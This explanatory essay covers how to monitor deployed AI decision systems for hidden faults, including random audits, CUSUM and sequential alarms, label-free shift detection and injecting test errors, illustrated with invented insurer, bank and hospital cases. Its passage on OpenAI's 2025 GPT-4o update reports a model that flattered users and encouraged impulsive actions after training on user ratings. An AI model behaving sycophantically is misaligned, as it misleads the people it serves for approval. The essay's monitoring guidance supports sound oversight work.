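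These methods test whether performance has changed, but Ansari and colleagues estimate the performance itself by calculating how many events the system's alerts prevented and adding them back. In the invented hospital, treatment prevented 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, or 0.04 per patient, and the system flagged a tenth of patients. The corrected positive predictive value is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60, which is the true value. If the hospital wrongly estimated that treatment prevented only 20 events, the corrected value would be 0.40. The hospital therefore needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, but it cannot fully test the assumptions behind that estimate. Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, and it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient.

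### Outcomes that nobody sees

In a hypothetical example, a bank's system receives 1,000 loan applications a month and approves 800, and 40 of those borrowers (5 per cent) default. A fault then makes the system confidently refuse another 100 applicants who are just as reliable as the ones it approves. The bank now makes 700 loans and 35 borrowers default, so the default rate is still 5 per cent, even though 95 more people who would have repaid are refused each month. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the system's decisions determine which cases' right answers become known. A count of approvals would reveal the drop from 800 to 700, but it would not show that the extra refusals were wrong.

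If the bank retrains its system on its own repayment records, the new version gets no examples of refused applicants repaying, so it may keep refusing similar applicants.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, *verification bias*, since at least 1983. It arises when a test result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination. Suppose a screening test is positive for 100 of 1,000 people, and biopsies find the disease in 60 of them. Another 20 people have the disease but tested negative, so they don't get biopsies. The test seems to have found every case, but it found only 60 of 80. The biopsies can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, just as the bank's repayment records reveal bad approvals but not bad refusals.

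### Reviewers who follow the system

Suppose a claims handler at the invented insurer reviews 100 of the system's decisions, and ten are wrong. A handler who works through each file from scratch might overturn nine. One who sees the system's answer first, and changes it only if something looks odd, might overturn two. The insurer would then record 98 per cent agreement and could mistake that for 98 per cent accuracy. If a fault doubled the wrong decisions to 20, this handler would overturn four at the same rate, so agreement would fall by only two percentage points while accuracy fell by ten.

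Confident errors may be especially prone to this, because a displayed confidence of 0.99 gives the handler a reason to defer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), lists signs of over-reliance among the problems of clinical AI, but also notes that there is little direct evidence from monitoring systems in live use. Deference could be one reason clinicians' overrides were such a weak signal in the hospital systems Kopanitsa followed.

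The insurer can hide the system's answer until the handler has entered a decision. Agreement is then some evidence that the answer is right, because the handler reached the same decision independently. But the handler spends as long on each claim as they would without the system, so the insurer can do this only for a sample. To find out how often handlers defer to the system in ordinary reviews, the insurer has to plant decisions it knows are wrong.

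### People with no reason to complain

The invented insurer's system usually makes 200 errors a day, half of them wrong rejections and half wrong payments. Suppose claimants contest 30 per cent of the wrong rejections and none of the wrong payments, which gives 30 justified complaints a day. The insurer then installs a more lenient version of the system, which makes 50 wrong rejections and 300 wrong payments a day. Daily errors rise from 200 to 350, but justified complaints fall from 30 to 15. A manager who judged the system by these complaints would wrongly conclude that its errors had halved.

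Some people with a reason to complain are also less likely to do so than others. Suppose customers who find the forms easy contest 40 per cent of wrong rejections, and those who struggle with the language contest 5 per cent. A fault that wrongly rejects 40 claims a day would then lead to 16 contests if the claims came from the first group, but only two if they came from the second. An alarm set at ten contests a day would miss the fault in the second group.

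### User reports at Anthropic and user approval at OpenAI

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three bugs that users noticed but the company's own tests did not detect, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. One bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

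The reports were hard to interpret because the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on the day of the traffic change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. Sorting the complaints by server might have shown the connection sooner. Once engineers identified a bug, though, the reports helped them find where else it occurred. They first saw one bug in the model Haiku 3.5, and complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug led them to reverse the change behind it there too.

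Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting it at every turn after that, so the model seemed forgetful. The last was an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

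The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, and a 3 per cent drop appeared only later, in one of a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the problems. Those complaints were public by 14 April, when Nolan (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, six days before the company reversed the last of the changes.

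Users' approval helped persuade OpenAI to launch a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

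Users' ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The cases differ in how users experienced the fault. A programmer whose assistant keeps forgetting the plan can see the problem and wants it fixed. One of the 2025 bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which was an obvious error. These bugs also hadn't been selected because users liked them. Flattery, by contrast, is pleasant when a user rates a reply, and any harm comes later, perhaps after the user has acted on bad advice. Because OpenAI had trained the flattering model on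 such ratings, a high rating could reflect the model's skill at earning ratings rather than a better answer.

User feedback can still help detect sycophancy. OpenAI monitored early use after the launch, including user feedback, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. It has since promised to block launches based on expert judgement even when user tests look good. Anthropic's accounts don't show that complaints are generally reliable, because they start from confirmed faults and look back. We can't tell from them how many waves of complaints had no fault behind them.

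### Auditing confident outputs at random

A random audit avoids the selection bias that affects complaints and repayments, because it doesn't depend on what the system decided or on who objects. Auditors should sample from the confident outputs and judge each case from the original documents without seeing the system's answer.

The number of cases needed depends on how rare the error is. If it affects a share *p* of outputs, the chance that *n* random cases contain no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The invented insurer's changed form causes 40 wrong decisions among 10,000, or 0.4 per cent. The insurer needs about 750 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example, because 0.996⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 200 audits a day, this takes nearly four days, during which the form causes about 150 wrong decisions. The audits take 125 hours of work at ten minutes per claim.

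Dividing 3 by the error's share of outputs gives roughly the number of cases needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An error that affects one output in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 cases, or 5,000 hours at the same pace. One example may not be enough, because the 750 claims would also contain about 15 unrelated errors and a single misread date might not stand out among them. The insurer needs about 1,570 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least three examples.

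The insurer can reduce the cost by sampling within slices. If it uses 40 versions of its forms and audits five claims from each every day, it still does 200 audits a day. On the changed form, 80 per cent of decisions are wrong, so the chance that all five audited decisions are correct is about one in 3,000. The saving depends on choosing the right slices beforehand, so it makes sense to keep part of the audit purely random.

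Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a system that would clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. British rules currently forbid this because a human must sign off each report. If the rules changed, hospitals would lose their usual check, which looks for discrepancies in radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest auditing the system by having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays it has called normal. They doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm instead, because staff typically report few problems with medical devices.

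They don't say how many X-rays radiologists should read, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They cite systems that detect over 99 per cent of abnormal X-rays when tuned for this use, but recognise only 28 to 67 per cent of normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal, and its system detects 99 per cent of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones. It clears 3,530 X-rays, including 30 abnormal ones. Radiologists would have to read about 350 of the cleared X-rays for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 30, so the audit would use up about a tenth of the reading that the system saved.

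That would show only that misses occur. Detecting that they had doubled in frequency would take many more readings. Radiologists miss things too, and they may look less carefully if they know the system has cleared an X-ray. The hospital could prevent that by mixing the audited X-rays into the ordinary worklist without a label. Nash and colleagues suggest randomly allocating normal X-rays to radiologists because those who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

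### Deciding some cases without the system

An audit can show whether the system misread a document, but not what would have happened if it had not raised an alert about a patient or had approved a loan it refused. To learn that, an operator has to override some of the system's decisions at random.

The invented bank could approve one in ten of the applicants its system refuses. If the system usually refuses 200 applicants a month and half of them would default, the bank would make 20 extra loans a month, of which about ten would default. When the fault adds 100 reliable applicants to the refused group, the expected default rate among the extra loans falls from 50 to 35 per cent. With about 30 such loans a month, the bank would probably need several months of loans to be sure of the change, and would also have to wait for the borrowers to repay or default.

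At the invented hospital, the harm is harder to accept. If the hospital withholds 100 alerts at random and doctors don't spot those patients by other means, 60 patients deteriorate instead of 20. The hospital learns the true share of correct alerts to within about ten percentage points, but 40 of the deteriorations were preventable. Ansari and colleagues compare this to running a randomised trial forever, and object that it puts patients at risk once the system has become part of standard care. Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's advice at random only for cases where doing so is ethical. Withholding is easiest to justify before a system's benefit is established, or where a competent person decides the case instead.

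That second condition holds at the insurer. It could send a random 1 per cent of claims, or 100 a day, straight to handlers who never see the system's decision. Those claimants would wait longer for an answer but would otherwise be no worse off. But the handlers would receive only one claim on the changed form every two days, so this comparison would reveal a general change in the system's decisions much sooner than a fault on one form.

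### Records outside the system's reach

A record can be free of the system's influence if somebody makes it before the decision or without knowing the decision. When a customer brings in a car with a cracked windscreen, the repair shop may note the date of the accident on its job sheet before the customer files a claim. If the insurer collected these sheets and compared their dates with those its system extracted, the changed form would produce mismatches within days. The comparison would work for paid claims as well as rejected ones, and it wouldn't require anybody to complain.

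Such records cost money to collect and rarely cover everything. Some shops won't write the date down, and a claimant who is lying about the accident can give the shop the same false date. The insurer also has to keep the shops' records separate from its own system, because if it sends them a form with the date already filled in, the dates will always match.

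## Turning a record into an alarm

To turn a log of contested decisions into a monitor, an operator has to choose which cases to count, the period to count them over, the normal level, the count that triggers an alarm and the person who responds. The invented insurer could specify a monitor like this.

| Part of the monitor | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Record | Contested decisions, logged by the call centre |
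| Slice | One version of one form, with about 50 claims a day |
| Baseline | 0.5 contests a day |
| Window | One day |
| Rule | Sound the alarm at five or more contests |
| Response | The claims supervisor on duty reads the contested forms within one working day |

### How many are too many

If claimants contest decisions independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events with a steady average rate. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *x* contests in a day is e^(−λ) λˣ / *x*!. At an average of 0.5, the form gets no contests on 61 per cent of days, one on 30 per cent and two on 8 per cent. The probability of five or more is 0.00017, so the insurer would get a false alarm about once in 5,800 days, or 16 years. On the changed form the average is 12, and the probability of five or more is 99 per cent.

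The insurer doesn't know in advance where a fault will appear, so it has to apply the rule widely. With 200 slices of this size, counting repair shops and regions as well as forms, it would get a false alarm about once a month. That seems tolerable if responding means reading five contested claims, which takes less than an hour. A limit of four would produce a false alarm every three days.

These figures depend on the baseline. After 100 normal days the insurer would have seen about 50 contests on the form, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.66 a day. At 0.66, false alarms would come more than three times as often as planned. The 100 days must also be normal, because a fault that was already present becomes part of the baseline. Many teams also can't count by slice. Participants in only four of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues described capturing information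 that would divide their cases into groups, such as the type of device a customer used.

### Small faults that last

Suppose a smaller fault makes the system get five claims a day wrong on the form instead of 40. Claimants contest 30 per cent of those five decisions and 0.4 per cent of the 45 right ones, which gives an average of 1.68 contests a day. The probability of five or more in a day is then 2.8 per cent, so the daily rule takes about 35 days on average to trigger an alarm. Because the rule counts each day separately, it can't detect a run of days that is unusual only when taken together, such as two contests a day for a fortnight.

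The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, does. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Each day the insurer updates a running score *S*:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of contests on day *t*, and *k*, the *reference value*, is a fixed amount subtracted every day. The alarm sounds when the score *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The score falls on days with fewer than *k* contests, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

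The reference value lies between the normal rate, λ₀, and the rate the insurer wants to detect, λ₁. For Poisson counts, the best choice is *k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀). To detect a rise from 0.5 to 2 contests a day, the insurer would set *k* = 1.5 / ln 4 = 1.08.

The threshold follows from the same two rates. A day with *x* contests is 4^(*x* − 1.08) times as likely at a rate of 2 as at a rate of 0.5, so each point on the score multiplies the evidence for a fault by four. By a standard theorem, the average time between false alarms is then at least 4^*h* days. At *h* = 6.25 that is about 5,800 days, the same as for the daily rule.

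Ten invented days during the smaller fault show how the score builds up.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 0.92 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 2.76 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 5.52 | 5.44 | 6.36 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, although no day had more than three contests. This wait is typical, because the score rises by 1.68 − 1.08 = 0.60 a day on average and so takes about 6.25 / 0.60 ≈ 10 days to reach the threshold of 6.25. This estimate ignores the days when the score stops at zero and the last jump past the threshold.

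Contests can take up to a week to arrive after a decision, which further delays both rules. With a full week added, the CUSUM takes about 17 days to raise an alarm and the daily rule about 42. By then the system has made about 85 wrong decisions on the form under the CUSUM and about 210 under the daily rule.

A longer window is a simpler alternative. If the insurer counted contests by calendar week and set the limit at 11, each form would raise a false alarm about once in 6,900 days. The insurer would detect the smaller fault after about 11 days if it began at the start of a week, and later otherwise. But it might not detect a rise to 12 contests a day until the end of the week, whereas the CUSUM would usually catch it on the first day.

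The CUSUM's advantage grows with the number of slices. Suppose the insurer wants a false alarm only about once a decade across all 200 slices. With the daily rule, it has to raise the limit from five to seven, which increases the average wait for the smaller fault from 35 days to 570. With the CUSUM, it has to raise the threshold by log₄ 200 = 3.8 points, which adds about six days to the wait.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

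An operator might instead run an ordinary significance test every day and investigate whenever the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. Each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, so the overall risk grows with every test. If each day's test uses only that day's data, the risk of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. If each test uses all the data so far, the tests overlap and the risk grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 37 per cent after 100 tests and continues to rise.

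The false-alarm rate of D3M, the disagreement monitor by Nguyen and colleagues, applies to a single batch. At a rate of 10 per cent and one batch a day, a healthy system would set off the alarm about once every ten days.

Running a single test on a large batch avoids repeated testing, but the operator doesn't know beforehand how much data they will need to detect a fault. A large batch can also make a trivial change statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models, in which every test for a change in the data was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

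Sequential tests allow an operator to look at the data as often as they like. They can be seen as a series of bets, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies to monitoring AI models. The invented insurer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets every day that the contest rate has risen, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. With the rates used above, a day without contests multiplies the money by 0.22, a day with one by 0.89, a day with two by 3.6 and a day with three by 14. If the rate hasn't risen, the insurer can't expect to gain, and the probability that its money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. So it can set the alarm at £20 and check every day, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5 per cent.

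The CUSUM uses the same bets but restarts from £1 whenever the money falls below that. It therefore reacts quickly to a fault that begins after years of normal operation, by which time a bettor who never restarted would have almost nothing left. But it is certain to give a false alarm eventually.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply sequential testing to a model's error rate when the right answers are available. They calculate an upper limit for the normal error rate and, after each new case, a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began. The lower limits form a *confidence sequence*, meaning they are all correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the operator sets. The guarantee on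 false alarms holds for any kind of change in the data if cases are independent and errors have a maximum size.

An average taken since the start reacts more slowly to a change the longer the system has run normally. If the invented insurer had the right answers for the changed form, it would see its error rate jump from 2 to 80 per cent. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average would cross the alarm threshold seven days after the change if 100 normal days came before it, and 69 days after if 1,000 did. Restarting the test every month would help, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, instead try to detect the change itself, and show that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

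### A sequential test without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, a 2024 paper by Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, adapts this test for operators who don't have the right answers. It replaces the real errors with estimates from a second model, trained on labelled cases to predict how wrong the main model is. Because such estimates tend to be poor, the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones.

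Suppose the invented insurer also has a model that estimates repair costs, and counts an error above £300 as large. The error is large in 10 per cent of labelled cases. The insurer sets a cut-off for the second model's estimates and flags every case above it. This flags 8 per cent of all cases, of which 6.4 percentage points are cases with large errors and 1.6 are false flags. Amoukou and colleagues search many pairs of cut-offs for the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags.

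Once the system is in use, the insurer can see only the share of cases flagged. If that share rises to 13 per cent, and false flags are still at most 1.6 per cent of all cases, at least 11.4 per cent of cases must have large errors. That is more than the original 10 per cent, so the alarm sounds once there are enough cases to rule out chance. The operator can set a limit on the probability of ever getting a false alarm, and the paper proves that the test stays within it.

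The proof assumes that false flags don't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held only about half the time in their own experiments. When it didn't, the increase was usually small, often below one percentage point, and they argue that it makes little practical difference.

This test is also slow to react, because flagged large errors must exceed *all* the large errors seen before. Most of the reported results come from a more sensitive version, which compares flagged large errors only with earlier flagged ones. In the repair-cost example, the rate of flagged large errors would have to rise above 6.4 per cent instead of 10 to trigger this version. Its guarantee covers a narrower claim, because flagged large errors can also become more common when the second model gets better at spotting them.

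In the largest experiment, Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets after removing most examples of certain groups, then gradually put the groups back. They also trained a model on 2014 census data from each American state and Puerto Rico, and applied it to the others over five years. For comparison, they ran a simpler monitor that averages the second model's estimates.

| Experiment and monitor | Harmful changes detected | Alarms that were false |
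|---|---|---|
| Removed groups, flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| Removed groups, average estimate | 67% | 41% |
| Census, flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census, average estimate | 1% | 19% |

In the experiment with removed groups, a change counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm using the real errors. The 83 per cent therefore measures how much the monitor loses by working without labels. It leaves out harmful changes that the monitor would have missed even with labels. The census result is probably closer to ordinary use. In that test, the monitor missed just over half of the harmful changes but rarely gave a false alarm.

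Another comparison tested the new method against Detectron, the older disagreement monitor, on health-survey data. With the largest samples, Detectron found 98 per cent of the harmful changes and the new method found 74 per cent, but 60 per cent of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4 per cent of the new method's. An operator who can check alarms easily might still prefer Detectron.

The image experiment shows that the method suits faults already represented in the second model's training cases. The main model was bad at classifying men with blond hair, and the change was to show it more of them. The second model had labelled examples of blond men to train on, so it could learn that the main model often got them wrong. In the invented insurer's case, by contrast, a second model trained on the old form would probably accept the misread dates as good grounds for rejection, so the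 flagged share wouldn't rise and no alarm would sound. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits only false alarms, not missed faults.

Solozobov tested this blind spot with 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. Changing the outcomes while leaving the applicants' data alone had exactly zero effect on four label-free measures, including the model's confidence. This was inevitable because none of the measures uses the outcomes, but it is a useful warning that even a combination of such measures can miss some faults.

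### Adding a few right answers

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free test to models that keep adapting during use. It drops the second model and flags cases where the main model has low confidence. The confidence scores need not be calibrated, as long as likely errors get lower scores than likely successes. The test's assumption is also weaker, because it allows false flags to increase if missed errors increase by at least as much. But the changed form gets a confidence of 0.99, so this version would flag almost none of its claims.

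In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are hard to check, so they add a small number of cases with known answers. A helper model judges many unlabelled cases, and the labelled ones show how far off its judgements are. Suppose the helper judges 3 per cent of the invented insurer's 10,000 decisions to be wrong. On the 200 audited claims, it judges 2.5 per cent to be wrong, but the auditors find 4 per cent. The corrected estimate is 3 + (4 − 2.5) = 4.5 per cent. Estimates corrected this way are right on average however bad the helper is, so the guarantee on false alarms needs no assumption about the helper.

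In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labels at about step 800, while the label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 and the label-only monitor at about step 530. Adding unlabelled cases therefore shortened the delay by between 12 and 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues allowed a generous total false-alarm risk of 25 per cent, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

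For the hypothetical insurer, a helper that reads the whole page could speed up the audit. A helper that receives the extracted data instead would save no time, but the audited claims would prevent the helper from making the error rate look normal. In either case, the insurer needs to calculate the estimate for each slice.

### When the normal level moves

A fixed limit works only while the expected count stays the same. After a hailstorm, the insurer might receive 150 claims a day through the form instead of 50. At the usual rate of one contest per 100 claims, it should expect 1.5 contests a day, and five or more would occur by chance about one day in 54. Raising the limit to eight restores the original false-alarm rate. In the CUSUM, the insurer triples the reference value and keeps the threshold the same. Because contests arrive up to a week after a decision, the expected count depends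 on the number of claims in the preceding days.

Weekly patterns cause a similar problem. If the call centre closes on Sundays, Monday's count covers two days and averages 1.0. The probability of five or more contests is then 0.0037, which is small for one form, but across 200 slices the insurer would get at least one false alarm on about half of all Mondays.

Comparing a form with the other forms on the same day removes many of these effects, since a storm or a postal strike affects them all. The comparison also hides a fault that affects all the forms, so the insurer should watch the total as well.

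The baseline also goes out of date. Solozobov compared each period with the same fixed reference, and in later years ordinary drift in loan applications was enough to push the combined alarm score to its maximum. But if the baseline updates automatically, say to the average of the last 30 days, any fault that lasts a month becomes part of it. It is safer to change the baseline only after an audit of recent cases has found the usual error rate.

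Delayed records can make a fault look like an improvement. Contests of recent decisions are still arriving, so a chart of contests by decision date always seems to fall at the end. The insurer should compare decisions of the same age. If half of all contests normally arrive within three days, a day's 50 decisions on the form should have led to 0.25 contests by then, compared with about six on the changed form.

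Contests can also stop because the call centre has stopped logging them. Any one form normally gets no contests in about 3 per cent of weeks, so a week with none is weak evidence that logging has stopped. But the insurer expects 99 contests a day across all claims, so a day with none almost certainly means the record is broken. The insurer therefore needs an alarm for counts that are too low.

The last difficulty arises when staff look through the data before choosing what to test. Among 1,000 healthy slices that each average 0.5 contests a day, at least one will have four or more on about five days in six. An analyst who finds that slice and calculates the odds for it alone gets one in 570, and may conclude that something is wrong. The remedy is to treat the slice as a new error hypothesis and test it on later days. If it has four or more contests again the next day, one in 570 is a fair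 estimate of the chance that a healthy slice would do so.

### Responding to the alarm

Leest and colleagues write that teams rarely get alerts they can act on. After an alert, staff match error messages from different systems by hand, contact the teams that supply the data and consult experts. Four of the seven focus groups came from teams at an early stage, which had basic tracking but seldom acted on it. An operator can prevent some of this by deciding on the response when it sets up the monitor.

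At the hypothetical insurer, the alarm goes to the claims supervisor on duty, with a named deputy. The message lists the form, the count, the expected count and links to the contested claims. The supervisor reads the original forms rather than the extracted data and looks for the *same* mistake in several claims, which is the sign of a fault. Wrong decisions alone don't confirm a fault, since about 60 per cent of contested decisions are wrong even in normal times.

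If the contested claims have nothing in common, the supervisor needs more evidence before closing the alarm. Under the smaller fault, one decision in ten on the form is wrong, so a random sample of ten claims would contain no errors 35 per cent of the time. A sample of 30 would contain none only 4 per cent of the time, and reading it takes about five hours.

Running a second monitor in parallel can help to narrow down the cause of an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) describes one monitor that responds only to changes in the inputs and another that responds to changes in how outcomes relate to inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the model's training data. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

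The insurer should require more evidence for a pause that creates more work. Sending the 50 daily claims on one form to handlers takes about eight hours of work a day, so the insurer can do it as soon as two contested claims show the same misreading. Sending all 10,000 would take more than 200 handlers, so it should require evidence that the fault extends beyond that form. Solozobov proposes a similar series of steps for lenders and fraud teams: more manual review, then stricter decision rules, then review by a committee, and finally restoring an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version wouldn't help with the changed form, because that version also reads the date from the old place.

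Next, the insurer has to find the people affected, most of whom won't have contested the decision. The excess contests began roughly on the last day the CUSUM score was zero, and the decisions behind them may be up to a week older. The supervisor can then read back through earlier forms until the mistake no longer appears. If the alarm for the changed form sounds on the fifth day, the insurer has 250 claims to decide again, which takes about 42 hours. These should include claims that were paid, since a misread date can also lead to a wrong payment.

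Correcting the decisions means paying the valid claims and writing to every affected claimant, including those who never objected. The insurer should also look for copies of the false dates, which may have entered customers' histories, a fraud score or the next version's training data. Claimants will keep contesting decisions for about a week after the repair because of letters already sent, so staff should count contests by the date of the decision when they check whether the repair worked.

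Finally, the insurer should record when somebody opened each alarm, what they read and why they closed it. An alarm counts as ignored if nobody opens it within one working day, or if somebody closes it without reading the original forms. The record should also show when staff muted the alarm. If the insurer has two real faults and 12 false alarms a year, six of every seven investigations will find nothing, and staff may start to skip them. If they ignore four of the 14, a colleague should investigate those four afterwards to find out whether either real fault was among them.

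## Injecting errors to test the monitor

The invented insurer's alarm, set at five contests a day, depends on claimants contesting about 30 per cent of wrong decisions, the call centre logging their calls under the right form, and the supervisor reading the message. The insurer could wait for a real fault to find out whether all this happens, or it could create one on purpose. Software engineers do something similar, called *chaos engineering*. For example, they might make a server unreachable to see how well the rest of the service keeps working. A test of a monitor has the narrower aim of finding out whether anyone would notice the fault.

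### Three places to inject an error

An operator can alter the records the monitor reads, corrupt inputs or outputs in a copy of the software, or place errors in the live workflow and stop them before they do harm. The insurer could use all three methods for its redesigned form.

| Where the error goes (invented example) | What this tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded signals: staff add contests to a stored log | The alarm rule | Whether a redesigned form would cause those contests |
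| An isolated copy: staff run claims on a new layout through a copy of the system | The software, from the scanned page to the alarm message | What customers and staff would do |
| The live workflow: employees submit test claims, and a block holds the letters and payments | The call centre and the supervisor as well | How many real customers would object |

To alter the recorded signals, the insurer takes the contest log from a period without known faults, picks a start date and adds the contests that the changed form would have caused. It has to simulate these because no customer received a wrong letter. For each of the 40 wrong decisions a day, a program adds a contest with a probability of 30 per cent, the rate found in past audits, and sets its date using a delay drawn from past cases. The program then applies the alarm rule day by day and repeats the simulation from many start dates.

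If contests arrive evenly over the seven days after a decision, the alarm sounds by the fourth day in about 77 per cent of runs and by the fifth in about 96 per cent. The insurer can also try smaller faults. Within two weeks, the alarm almost always sounds with 20 wrong decisions a day, but it sounds in about 87 per cent of runs with ten a day and in only 22 per cent with five.

These results depend on the past contest rate. People who read "accident before start of policy" may object more or less often than people rejected for other reasons. If they contested only 10 per cent of the wrong decisions, the form would produce about four contests a day, and the count would reach five on just over a third of days. The insurer should repeat the test with several contest rates.

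A test on the stored log takes very little work, and the log includes the busy Mondays and hailstorms that a formula leaves out. But the test is nearly circular, because a rule with a limit of five will respond to 12 extra contests. It also cannot show that the system would misread the form.

For this test, the insurer needs an isolated copy of the system that cannot send letters or money. Staff take 50 old claims whose right decisions they know, print the same details on a new layout, scan the pages and feed them in. They can then see whether the copy reads the policy number as a date and whether it reports 0.99 confidence. They may also find problems that nobody suspected. For example, if the software identifies the form's version from a code in the footer and the new layout has no footer, the copy would file these claims under "unknown", and any contests would accumulate in a category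 that nobody monitors.

The result depends on where in the software staff insert the error. Overwriting the date in the extracted data bypasses the step that reads the page, and changing the final decision to a rejection bypasses the decision step as well. An error inserted early tests more of the software but may not affect the final decision. For example, the system might find the correct date by its printed heading and decide the claim correctly. That is a good sign for the system, but it leaves the monitor untested, so staff can then insert the error at a later step.

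An isolated copy sends no letters, so nobody can contest its decisions. The insurer again has to simulate the contests from past rates, this time only for the claims that the copy got wrong. The copy may also differ from the live service. For example, one of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers, and a copy running on a single server could not have reproduced it.

In the live workflow, employees with test policies submit claims on the new layout by post. The live system rejects the claims, a block stops the letters and any payments from going out, and the employees phone the call centre to object. The insurer learns whether the agents log these calls as contested decisions on the right form, and whether the supervisor opens the alarm. It does not learn how many customers would phone, because the employees are told to phone.

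The test also needs enough calls. Suppose the agents log only four in five contests correctly. With five test calls in one day, the count reaches the limit only about half the time, even if an occasional real contest adds to it. With eight calls, it reaches the limit about 96 per cent of the time. If the alarm doesn't go off, the organiser should look up each call in the log before concluding that the alarm rule is at fault.

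### The procedure

The steps are much the same wherever the error goes. The details here are for the hypothetical insurer.

1. **Choose the error from a written hypothesis.** Here it is the one about the changed form. Whoever designs the error should preferably not know the alarm rule, because it is easy to invent a fault that the rule is bound to catch.
2. **Set its size and start time.** The insurer tries 5, 10, 20 and 40 wrong decisions a day, including sizes that it expects to miss. It picks start dates at random, so that some faults begin just before a weekend.
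3. **Keep a separate record.** The organiser writes down each claim number, what changed and when. Neither the people who run the monitor nor the software under test can read this record.
4. **Confirm that the error happened.** If the system misreads only 20 of the 50 test claims, the monitor had 20 errors to find and not 50.
5. **Run clean controls.** Staff print the same 50 claims on the old layout, then scan and submit them in the same way. If these also set off the alarm, the cause may be the printing or the scanner.
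6. **Measure detection and delay.** The insurer sets a time limit in advance, such as two weeks. It counts the faults that set off the alarm within the limit, and for each of these it notes the number of days and wrong decisions before the alarm.
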